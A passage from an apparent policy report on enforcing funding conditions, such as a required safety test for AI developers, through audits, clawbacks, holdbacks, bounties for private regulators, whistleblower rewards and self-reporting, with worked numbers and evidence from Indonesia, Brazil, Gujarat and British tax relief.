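With $5 million recoverable, a $1 million bonus lowers the necessary audit rate from 73% to 61%. That saves about $24,000 in audit costs, but the funder would pay a compliant developer an average of $576,000 in bonuses. The bonus therefore makes sense only if the funder takes the money out of the original award. Unlike a clawback, a bonus still gives a developer with nothing left to seize an incentive to comply.

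Random checks are not always best. If a funder can check a claim before paying but cannot fine a liar, any award made without a check will attract false claims. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) sets out the best rule for a single applicant, which Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman derived in 2014. The funder either pays without checking, or pays only claims above a threshold, after checking each one. Suppose the project's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.05. The funder should pay without a check if keeping the money is worth less than about 0.27. If keeping it is worth 0.40, the funder should reject claims below 0.45 and check all the rest.

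Withholding payment after visible failures is a poor substitute for audits when harms are rare. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models companies that can skip a costly safety step and lose their payment only if an inspector finds out or harm follows. Suppose skipping the step saves a company $2 million and leads to visible harm 1% of the time. Without inspections, the company would take the step only if it had at least $200 million at stake. With $10 million at stake, a perfectly accurate inspection about 19% of the time would be enough.

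Fallah and Jordan also considered how to divide a limited number of inspections among several companies. In their case study, the companies differ only in inspection cost, and the funder may do best to ignore a large share of the expensive ones. This gives companies a reason to make themselves hard to inspect. A funder can reduce that incentive by requiring access and good records as conditions of the award, so that obstruction is a breach.

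### When auditing does not pay

An announced audit rate may not be credible, because carrying out the audits may no longer save the funder money once the threat of them has deterred breaches. This is called the commitment problem. In the running example, an audit costs $0.2 million and recovers an average of $6 million (0.6 × $10 million) if the developer is in breach. Leaving false alarms aside, audits pay for themselves only if at least 3.3% of developers (0.2/6) are in breach, or 6.7% if $5 million is recoverable instead of $10 million. A funder that had deterred everyone would therefore save money by cancelling its audits, and developers that expected it to do so would start to breach.

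Universal breach cannot last either, because audits would then be very profitable. In the standard audit game the two sides settle at rates that leave each of them indifferent. With c for the cost of an audit, and again ignoring false alarms, these are

audit rate = S / (d·R)

breach rate = c / (d·R)

With $10 million recoverable, the funder audits 33% of developers, and 3.3% of all developers breach. The breach rate does not depend on S, the developer's saving, so if the required test cost twice as much, the funder would audit 67% of developers and the breach rate would stay the same. Cheaper audits, more accurate audits or a larger recoverable amount would lower the breach rate.

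False alarms can make the funder's threat to audit credible for a bad reason. If 5% of audits of compliant developers lead to a mistaken $10 million clawback, a funder that keeps the money collects $500,000 on average from each compliant developer it audits. An audit costs $200,000, so the funder would profit from auditing developers it knew to be honest. It should at least exclude money from disputed findings when it decides how many audits to run.

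A funder can restore credibility by giving up some discretion. It could pay for a fixed number of audits in advance and choose which recipients to audit by public lottery, so that cancelling would save no money and people would notice. It could also put someone else in charge of audits. For income tax, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government can hand audit policy to a manager, with a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals, and do as well as if it could bind itself. Committing directly to the same totals works less well. The manager's incentives must differ from the government's, because the government would want to save the cost of auditing honest taxpayers.

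### What a reported breach proves

The meaning of an audit report depends on how common breaches are. If x is the share of recipients in breach, the probability that a reported breach is real is

x·d / (x·d + (1 − x)·e)

Suppose 10% of developers are in breach and the funder audits 1,000 at random. The audits catch 60 of the 100 in breach, but also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 that complied. Only 60 of the 105 reported breaches, or 57%, are real.

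| Share of developers in breach | Chance that a reported breach is real | Chance that a developer with a clean audit is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 6.7% | 46% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 84% | 15% |

A funder that deters breaches well therefore has more reason to doubt each one its auditors report. At the audit game's breach rate of 3.3%, about seven in ten reported breaches would be mistakes. Findings are more reliable when the funder chooses whom to audit based on a tip or a suspicious record, because breaches are more common in that group.

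The funder can also order a second audit before it claws anything back. If the two audits make independent errors, a breach that both report is real 94% of the time when 10% of developers are in breach. But the second audit will clear some guilty developers, so the combined detection rate falls to 36%. The funder then needs an audit rate of 56% instead of 36% to deter breaches, which raises its average cost of auditing a compliant developer from $73,000 to about $117,000, but cuts that developer's average loss from false alarms from $182,000 to about $14,000.

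That is a worthwhile trade-off if the errors are independent, but they often won't be. If the first auditor wrongly reported a breach because the developer kept poor files, a second auditor reading the same files will probably make the same mistake. It would be better for the second auditor to use different evidence, such as interviews with the people who ran the test.

### Measuring the breach rate

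A funder that audits only suspicious recipients cannot tell how common breaches are among the rest. Random audits can supply that figure. If a share f of randomly chosen recipients receives an adverse report, the breach rate is

x = (f − e) / (d − e)

Suppose auditors report breaches by 70 (20%) of 350 randomly chosen developers. With the running example's error rates, about 27% of developers are in breach, give or take 8 percentage points for sampling error. If the auditors reported breaches by only 5%, false positives alone could explain the result.

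Random checks led the British government to conclude that it had greatly underestimated error and fraud in its tax relief for research and development. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had estimated that they made up 3.6% of the relief in 2020–21, or £336 million. After it began checking randomly selected claims from small and medium-sized businesses, it raised the estimate for that year to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) called for action on abuse, but not at the expense of genuine claims.

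HMRC's annual report and accounts for 2025 to 2026 describes the third round of these checks, which covered 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024. HMRC oversampled large claims because earlier rounds had found more error and fraud among them. By the time of the estimate it had finished 334 enquiries, and 109 of those claims, or 33%, included some spending that did not qualify. It then applied a multiplier for problems its caseworkers might have missed, which is a version of the correction above. For large businesses, it reviewed a separate random sample of 106 claims.

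HMRC put error and fraud at 6.4% of the relief for 2023–24, or £493 million. The share of money is much smaller than the share of faulty claims because many claims were only partly wrong. The uncertainty range was 3.8% to 11.1%, which is wide for a programme that costs billions of pounds a year. HMRC's latest figure, for 2025–26, is 5.3%, or £475 million, but it is a projection from the earlier checks. Results from that year's random enquiries will probably not appear until the 2028–29 accounts. A funder that uses random audits to set its audit rate will therefore often rely on an old breach rate.

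The same document contains a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the British government's accounts. He has qualified his opinion on this relief every year since 2019–20 because error and fraud exceeded his threshold of 1% of spending. He is now considering a higher threshold because getting below 1% may cost more than it is worth. This resembles the audit game, in which further auditing stops being worth its cost while some breaches remain.

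### When losing future funding is the only sanction

A funder that cannot recover its money can still refuse to pay again. In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026) modelled an administrator that pays the same agency an advance for one project after another. The administrator does not know whether the agency is one that always carries out the project or an opportunistic one that will keep the advance if that pays better. For each project, it decides whether to fund the agency and whether to set up an audit programme, and the agency sees the decision before it acts. The programme inspects the project with a fixed probability, and inspections are always accurate.

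An agency's reputation is the probability, given its record, that it is reliable. In Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's equilibrium, the administrator refuses to fund agencies whose reputation is below a lower cutoff, always audits those between the lower cutoff and an upper one, and funds those above the upper cutoff without audits. The upper cutoff is 1 − c/v, where c is now the cost of the audit programme and v is the value of a completed project. Above it, an opportunist is so unlikely that auditing isn't worth its cost, which is another form of the commitment problem.

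When its reputation is between the two cutoffs, an opportunistic agency sometimes completes the project and sometimes takes the money. If the first inspection finds that it took the money, it never receives funding again. If the inspection finds that it completed the project, its reputation rises exactly to the upper cutoff, where the administrator audits only some advances, chosen at random.

Clean audits then no longer help an administrator tell whether an agency is reliable, however many there are. A reliable agency completes every project, and an opportunistic one completes every project covered by the audit programme, so both have the same audit record. The opportunistic agency pockets all the unaudited advances and can continue indefinitely without an adverse finding. The audits still serve a purpose, because without them it would pocket every advance.

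To see the effects of better auditing, suppose a project costs $1 million and is worth $2 million when completed. The audit programme costs $0.4 million and inspects half of the projects it covers. Both sides value a payment in the next round at 80% of the same payment today. The administrator starts with 400 agencies, half of them reliable.

| | Starting case | Audit programme costs half as much | Programme inspects 80% at the same cost |
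|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| Upper cutoff | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Opportunistic agencies that keep their funding, out of 200 | 50 | 22 | 50 |
| Share of projects that these agencies complete | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| Projects completed per round in the long run | 225 | 211 | 234 |
| Value to the administrator per agency | $1.00 million | $1.33 million | $1.25 million |

Cheaper audits reduce the number of completed projects. The administrator keeps auditing until it is 90% sure an agency is not an opportunist, so a clean first inspection has to be stronger evidence than before, which requires fewer opportunists to pass. The share of opportunists that complete the first inspected project falls from a quarter in the starting case to a ninth. The rest lose their funding, so the projects they would sometimes have completed are lost. The administrator is still better off, because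 it spends less on audits and on agencies that take its money.

Better detection at the same cost leaves the upper cutoff unchanged, so just as many opportunists survive. They complete more projects because cheating on an audited one is more likely to lose them their funding. The administrator therefore needs fewer unaudited advances to make future funding worth having. But if the administrator has to pay for each additional inspection, better detection can leave it worse off when an agency is close to the upper cutoff.

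The fall in completed projects depends on the assumption that the administrator never replaces an agency it has dropped. A real funder would usually give the money to somebody else, and delivery might well rise if there were a decent supply of new applicants. The comparison also covers only agencies that the administrator would audit at either cost, so it leaves out some agencies with worse reputations that get funding only when audits are cheaper. The assumption of perfect inspections is more damaging for the running example, because Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's equilibrium breaks down if an honest agency can fail an audit. The advice least affected by these assumptions is not to judge an audit reform by delivery alone, and not to read a long clean record as proof of what happens when nobody checks.

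### Random or scheduled inspections

A recipient with continuing obligations can prepare for an inspection if it knows the date. Suppose a developer must maintain a security team all year but could dismiss it and rehire it within a month. If the funder inspected every December, the developer could go without the team for most of the year. If the funder instead inspects with a probability of one in twelve each month, it still averages one inspection a year, but the developer faces the same risk of inspection every month.

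Scheduled inspections are better for learning. Little is likely to have changed just after an inspection, so the funder learns almost nothing from inspecting again soon afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out how to combine the two purposes. In its model, a firm's effort affects the quality of its product, which changes only gradually, and the firm cares about its public reputation. A regulator pays for inspections that reveal the current quality.

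If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, it should inspect at random, with the same probability at every moment. If it mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement, it should inspect at fixed intervals. When both matter, it should leave recently inspected firms alone for a set period, then inspect some of them immediately and put the rest into a pool for random inspection. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example where random visits are suitable. Their example for scheduled visits is aircraft safety checks, which the American aviation regulator requires after a set number of flight hours.

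The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, where the employer dismisses the worker if an inspection reveals shirking. They find that periodic inspections are best when effort mainly brings a breakthrough closer, and random ones are best when it mainly delays a breakdown. By that reasoning, scheduled reviews suit a research grant, and surprise inspections suit a promise to keep a system secure.

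Predictable inspections can also secure compliance if recipients report their own lapses. In the best arrangement found in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector visits at regular intervals but suspends the visits while the recipient admits to being out of compliance. Suspending them saves the inspector the cost of confirming what it already knows.

For the test in the running example, the timing is simpler because a breach can happen only at release. The funder can wait until then and draw lots to decide whether to audit. The remaining risk is that a developer keeps saying it has not yet released the model, perhaps while supplying it privately to customers. Ravikumar and Zhang (2012), in *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, studied a similar problem with taxpayers who start on a low income and may later move permanently to a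 high one. In their model, the best policy is to begin random audits only after a taxpayer's reports of low income have continued past a threshold. A funder could likewise start checking once a release is unusually late.

### Evidence from audited governments

The clearest evidence that audits change behaviour comes from an experiment on village roads in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that had each received money to surface a road, at an average cost of about $8,900 per project. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, the study's field staff told villages after the award, but before construction, that an audit was certain, and the government's audit agency later confirmed this by letter. Auditors visited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction, mainly to show that the threat was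 real.

Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Independent engineers dug ten core samples in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost without corruption. The gap between the cost estimated from these data and the cost in the village's accounts averaged about 24% of spending.

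Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, enough for the audits to be cost-effective. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom amounted to proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. Officials had more to fear from the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. In the deterrence condition, the audit rate was at its maximum, but the detection rate and the penalty were both low.

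Some of the misconduct seems to have changed form. In the audited villages, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors were less likely to treat as a breach. Inviting villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money increased attendance by about 40% but had little effect on total losses. It did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a reason to check their own pay, while no one person bore the loss when a supplier delivered too little rock.

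Brazil offers evidence on a much larger scale. Its federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003 and had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place, checking documents and inspecting public works. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group, and an earlier audit made later legal action against the municipality's politicians 20% more likely.

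The 8% is a proportion of existing corruption, whereas Olken's eight percentage points were about a third of average missing spending. The studies also measured different effects. Both groups in Brazil had the same chance of a future audit, so the comparison captures only the added effect of having been audited. Avis and colleagues think that mayors were unsure how many lotteries the government would hold, and that they raised their estimate of the risk after an audit. Municipalities with local media also reduced corruption by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that the government audited. Announcing an audit rate is therefore not enough, and a funder may need to carry out some audits where other recipients can see them.

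An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe, tested the effect of threatening an audit. In 2009 the Brazilian audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The proportion of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect faded in later rounds. One difference is that Brazil's lottery prevented politicians from anticipating an audit.

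Avis and colleagues also used a model fitted to the Brazilian data to compare more audits with harsher penalties. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% reduced corruption by about 9.8%. Raising the probability of an audit by 10% reduced it by 9.3% among second-term mayors and 14.6% among first-term mayors, who could still stand for re-election. For second-term mayors the two policies are almost interchangeable, as in Becker's argument about offenders who are indifferent to risk. These results are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors weigh risks. The larger effect on first-term mayors suggests that audits work better on people who still want something from those who will read the results.

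## Choosing who does the checking and how they are paid

The running example has so far used a detection rate of 60%, whoever carries out the audit. In practice, the rate depends on what the auditor knows, how hard they work and who pays them.

### The funder's staff and hired auditors

A funder's own staff have no financial reason to please the recipient, and they know the history of the award. But they may lack the expertise to judge specialised work, and the officials who chose a recipient may not want to report that it failed.

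Many funders let the recipient hire an outside auditor, as DSIT does for its grant recipients' spending. This costs the funder little and works fairly well when the auditor only has to check invoices. But the auditor's income depends on the recipient, so an auditor that reports breaches may lose clients to one that does not. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to American proposals to let AI developers choose and pay their own certifiers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many existing assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

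### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest matters. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler exhaust, and reports to the state regulator. To keep auditors honest, the rules limited each firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports.

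*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and many auditors evidently did not take them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid these auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also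 depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the team also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
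| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings, for all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, probably because these attracted little attention. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

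Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts need each other, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, as the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

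More honest reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the gap to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

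The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved serious penalties mainly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

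The Gujarat figures give a rough estimate of how much a captive auditor would reduce detection in the running example. Under the old system, about 44% of readings broke the limit in back-checks, but auditors reported only about 16%, or little more than a third of the violations. If auditors chosen by AI developers suppressed breaches at the same rate, the detection rate would fall from 60% to about 21%. Even with no false alarms, the funder would need an audit rate of 95% instead of 36%. An independent audit could therefore cost more than twice as much and still be the cheaper way to deter a breach.

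Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, and the most polluting plants may have been among them. Reassigning auditors every year would also be wasteful where they need months to understand a client, as they might with an AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such work.

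### Bounties and vigilant payments

Even an honest auditor may invest too little in finding breaches, especially if the work requires new tools. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for private regulators of AI companies. In the model, the government sets safety targets and every company must hire a licensed private regulator. Regulators choose to be high-quality, which is more expensive, or low-quality. The government cannot tell which they have chosen, so a flat fee would give them no reason to choose high quality.

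The government could instead pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. The alternative is a "vigilant" payment, which goes to every regulator but which the government claws back if the regulator misses a breach. The outcome depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| r_h | Profit of a high-quality regulator before any government payment | −1 |
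| r_l | Profit of a low-quality regulator before any government payment | 0 |
| p_h | Chance that a high-quality regulator detects an unsafe company | 0.6 |
| p_l | Chance that a low-quality regulator detects an unsafe company | 0 |
| g | Government payment | 1.2 |

The regulator moves first. Companies see how good it is, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Bova and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, which means starting with the last move. In the cases they focus on, companies behave safely if the regulator is high-quality and unsafely if it is low-quality. The regulator can predict this, so it compares the profit it would make at each level of quality.

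| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Safe | −1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 0 | 0, because it loses the payment |

If regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a high-quality regulator cannot recover its costs, because companies behave safely for fear of being caught and it catches nobody. A low-quality regulator breaks even, so regulators choose low quality and companies remain unsafe. A larger bounty does not help, because a high-quality regulator would still catch nobody. If low-quality regulators occasionally caught an unsafe company, a larger bounty would make low quality even more attractive.

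The vigilant payment makes high quality the better choice if

r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

The top of the fraction is the profit that a regulator gives up by choosing quality. The detection rate is squared because two companies compete in the model, and a regulator that faces two unsafe companies keeps its payment only if it catches both. With the paper's values, the payment must exceed (0 + 1)/(1 − 0) = 1, so 1.2 is enough. If low-quality regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would be too little.

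Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stayed low-quality and companies stayed unsafe. Vigilant payments made high-quality regulators common but not universal. When companies became safe regardless of who was watching, some regulators cut their spending, and unsafe behaviour could return. Larger payments kept more regulators at high quality, but sometimes slowed companies down when speed was worth the risk by the model's measure of welfare.

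The most demanding assumption is that the government always discovers the breaches that a regulator misses. Suppose it discovers only a share m of them. If low-quality regulators detect nothing, they keep the payment the rest of the time, and the condition becomes

g·m > r_l − r_h

A payment of 1.2 then works only if the government discovers more than 83% of missed breaches. If it discovers half, the payment has to exceed 2. A government that could discover most breaches by itself would need private regulators less, although it may learn of many only after an accident.

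The case against bounties also depends on companies seeing how good their regulator is and adjusting to it. If companies behaved unsafely regardless of their regulator, a high-quality regulator would catch 60% of them, and any bounty above about 1.67 would cover the regulator's costs. Bounties may therefore suit a market where breaches are common and recipients know little about their auditors.

The model also leaves out collusion, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, and false alarms. A regulator that loses money only when it misses a breach has a reason to report every doubtful case. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat resembles the vigilant payment, since every auditor received a fee but less accurate auditors received a smaller one. The model assumes the government already has the information that back-checks provided in Gujarat.

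The main result holds in later work. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the journal version of the study, reports that combining the two payments weakens the vigilant one, and that spending more on bounties does not reduce risk. Vigilant payments also help less when there are about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which matters because few companies build the most advanced systems. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents a related model that adds users who decide whether to trust an AI system, and regulators that may pursue their own interests. It finds that users who can tell good regulation from bad are vital to effective regulation.

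### Other agencies and the public

A funder can also get help from people it does not pay. Many American states have laws that require the agency granting a business subsidy to disclose details such as the size of the subsidy or the number of jobs created. Some of these laws require reports to other state agencies, and some require publication. *Tax Subsidy Disclosure and Local Economic Effects* (de Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2025) found that the two kinds of law had very different effects.

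*Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*, a summary from de Simone's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that the study covered 48,243 subsidies in 27 states between 2008 and 2015, worth $330,000 on average. The researchers left out the largest deals, which the press tends to follow anyway. Subsidies led to more local jobs where the law required the granting agency to report to other agencies. These laws reduced the cost of each new job by up to $8,100, and the average county could have created the same number of jobs with 1.2 to 1.7 fewer subsidies.

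Publication had little effect on jobs, largely because governments got around it. Some switched to kinds of incentive that the laws did not cover, while others posted information too old to use. De Simone suggests that officials may fear a backlash if the jobs do not appear, or may want to hide favours to friends. Outdated information online is less likely to stop another agency from checking, and that agency may hold payroll or tax records that show whether the jobs exist.

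The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the laws at random. About 93% of the states had an internal reporting law at some point in the period, which leaves very few that never had one. The results also depend on how the researchers classify disclosure. An earlier draft, *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (2022), used different categories and found job gains from disclosure laws only where recipients had made specific job commitments.

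The findings show that publishing agencies can easily defeat publicity, not that publicity is useless. The public also needs a reason to look, as Olken's villagers had when their own wages were missing. A funder that wants outsiders to check an award should probably publish each condition, its deadline and the latest result on a fixed schedule, and let someone other than the granting office run the website.

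### Rewards for insiders

Employees often know about a breach long before an auditor does, but reporting it can end their careers. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows of a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf for a share of the proceeds. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates. If the department takes over the case and it succeeds, the person generally receives 15% to 25%. If the department declines and the person wins alone, the share is 25% to 30%. The Act also gives employees remedies against retaliation, including reinstatement and double back pay.

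The rewards can be large because a defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the running example involved federal money and a court counted the whole $10 million award as the loss, the developer would owe at least $30 million and the insider could receive $4.5 million to $9 million. But the insider gets a share of what the government actually collects, so if the developer had only $3 million left, the reward would fall to between $450,000 and $900,000.

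Even occasional tips can replace a lot of routine auditing. Let w be the chance that an insider reports a breach, and suppose that the funder audits after every tip and that nobody accuses a compliant developer. A breach then leads to an audit with probability w + (1 − w)·q, and the deterrence condition becomes

[w + (1 − w)·q]·d·R − q·e·R ≥ S

If insiders report one breach in five, the necessary audit rate in the running example falls from 36% to about 19%. The rate would fall further if insiders told auditors where to look, since auditors would then be more likely to find the breach.

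The Act punishes only knowing or reckless falsehoods, so a developer that skipped the test might escape liability unless it also claimed or implied that it ran one. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. A funder can make such cases easier by requiring a signed statement that the test took place and by making clear that payment depends on it. Private foundations and governments elsewhere cannot rely on the Act, but they can offer their own rewards and forbid recipients to silence staff with confidentiality agreements.

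Large rewards may also tempt insiders to wait while the loss grows, or to bring weak cases. The American law discourages waiting by letting only the first person who files bring a claim based on a given set of facts. A funder that investigates tips itself should still keep its audits accurate, because an employee with a grudge can make an honest recipient look suspicious.

### Breaches that recipients report themselves

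Recipients' progress reports are the cheapest source of information and the easiest to falsify. A recipient will seldom admit a breach if confessing means repaying as much as getting caught would. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added voluntary reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. They found that it saves the authority money, because it does not have to detect people who come forward, and that it gives those people a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

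The deterrence condition determines the right discount for developers that confess. At an audit rate of 36%, a developer that breaches and keeps quiet has about a 22% chance of losing $10 million, an average loss of $2.18 million. If the funder asks for slightly less than that from developers that confess, a developer in breach does better to report itself. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaching costs almost as much as before. The funder collects nearly the same amount on average and saves about $73,000 in expected audit costs for each developer that comes forward. It also learns of the untested model sooner and can insist on a late test.

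The funder has to keep the full audit rate for developers that report nothing, because the threat of an audit gives them a reason to confess. It must also withdraw the offer before it announces whom it will audit. Otherwise a developer could wait for the draw and confess only if selected. Its average loss would then be about $0.8 million, well below the $2 million it saves by skipping the test.

Developers have more reason to confess a breach when insiders might report it. If insiders report one breach in five and the audit rate stays at 36%, a developer that stays silent about a breach loses about $2.9 million on average, so the funder can charge a developer that confesses almost that much.

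The False Claims Act offers only a small discount of this kind. A court may reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to no less than twice if the defendant reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully. The defendant must come forward before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation. Leaving aside the penalties for each claim, a defendant can expect to save money by confessing only if it thinks the government has more than a two-in-three chance of catching it. Few funders audit often enough to create that much risk, so a clawback clause meant to encourage confessions needs a much larger discount.

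## Deciding when to release the money

A discount for confessing gives little incentive to a recipient that has already spent the award. A funder can avoid this problem by withholding part of the money until it has checked compliance.

Suppose the funder in the running example wants $4 million of the $10 million to depend on the test. It can pay everything on signing and reclaim $4 million if an audit reports a breach. Or it can pay $6 million on signing and the other $4 million after the model's release, unless an audit reports a breach. Under both contracts the developer ends up with $6 million after an adverse report and $10 million otherwise. With H for the holdback, the deterrence condition is therefore the same as for a clawback of equal size:

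q·(d − e)·H ≥ S

At $4 million, the funder needs an audit rate of at least 2 / (0.55 × 4), or 91%. Unlike a clawback, a holdback with that audit rate deters even a developer with nothing to seize, because the funder never has to recover the money.

### Who has to sue

If the parties disagree, a funder with a clawback has to sue, prove the breach and then collect, whereas under a holdback, as under a letter of credit, the funder has the money and the developer has to sue. Holding the money helps a funder that cannot prove a real breach, but also one that wants to avoid paying a developer that complied.

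Legal costs matter most when the sum is small. If a lawsuit costs $0.5 million and a justified claim succeeds 80% of the time, nobody gains by suing for less than $625,000. Below that amount, a funder could not enforce a clawback and a developer could not contest an unfair holdback. Putting the money in escrow and letting an independent expert settle disputes would remove the funder's reason to look for faults, but the developer would still have to wait for its money.

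### The cost of waiting

Waiting is expensive for a company that has to borrow. If the developer borrows the $4 million at 12% a year for the 18 months between signing and release, it pays $4 million × 0.12 × 1.5, or about $0.72 million, in interest. A government that borrows at 4% saves $0.24 million by paying later, so the two sides together lose $0.48 million. A developer that has other sources of money will probably ask for a larger award to cover its interest.

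Holding back more allows the funder to audit less often, but the saving is small compared with the extra interest.

| Holdback | Lowest audit rate that deters | Average audit cost | Developer's interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.64 million | 100% | $200,000 | $655,000 | $855,000 |
| $4 million | 91% | $182,000 | $720,000 | $902,000 |
| $6 million | 61% | $121,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,201,000 |
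| $10 million | 36% | $73,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,873,000 |

The cheapest option is to combine the smallest holdback with an audit that is certain to happen, the opposite of Becker's rare checks and large penalties. Even counting the interest the funder saves, a larger holdback would be cheaper only if the developer could borrow at less than about 3.7 percentage points above the funder's rate. A bank guarantee at the 2% fee assumed earlier would be cheaper than any of these holdbacks, but few banks would charge so little to a company that pays 12% to borrow.

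The funder also has to pay promptly after the release, because the developer weighs the $2 million it would save immediately by skipping the test against money it will receive later. If the audit takes six months, the $4 million holdback is worth about $3.77 million at the time of release, and the necessary audit rate rises to 96%. If the audit takes a year, the holdback is worth only $3.57 million, and even an audit that is certain to happen does not deter a breach.

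### Recipients who doubt the funder

A holdback is a promise to pay, and it gives no incentive to a recipient that does not believe the promise. Let t be the developer's estimate of the chance that the funder will pay what it owes. The condition becomes

t·q·(d − e)·H ≥ S

If the funder holds back $4 million and is certain to audit, t must be at least 91%. If the developer is less confident than that, perhaps because the funder's budget is under threat, the funder cannot make up for it with more audits.

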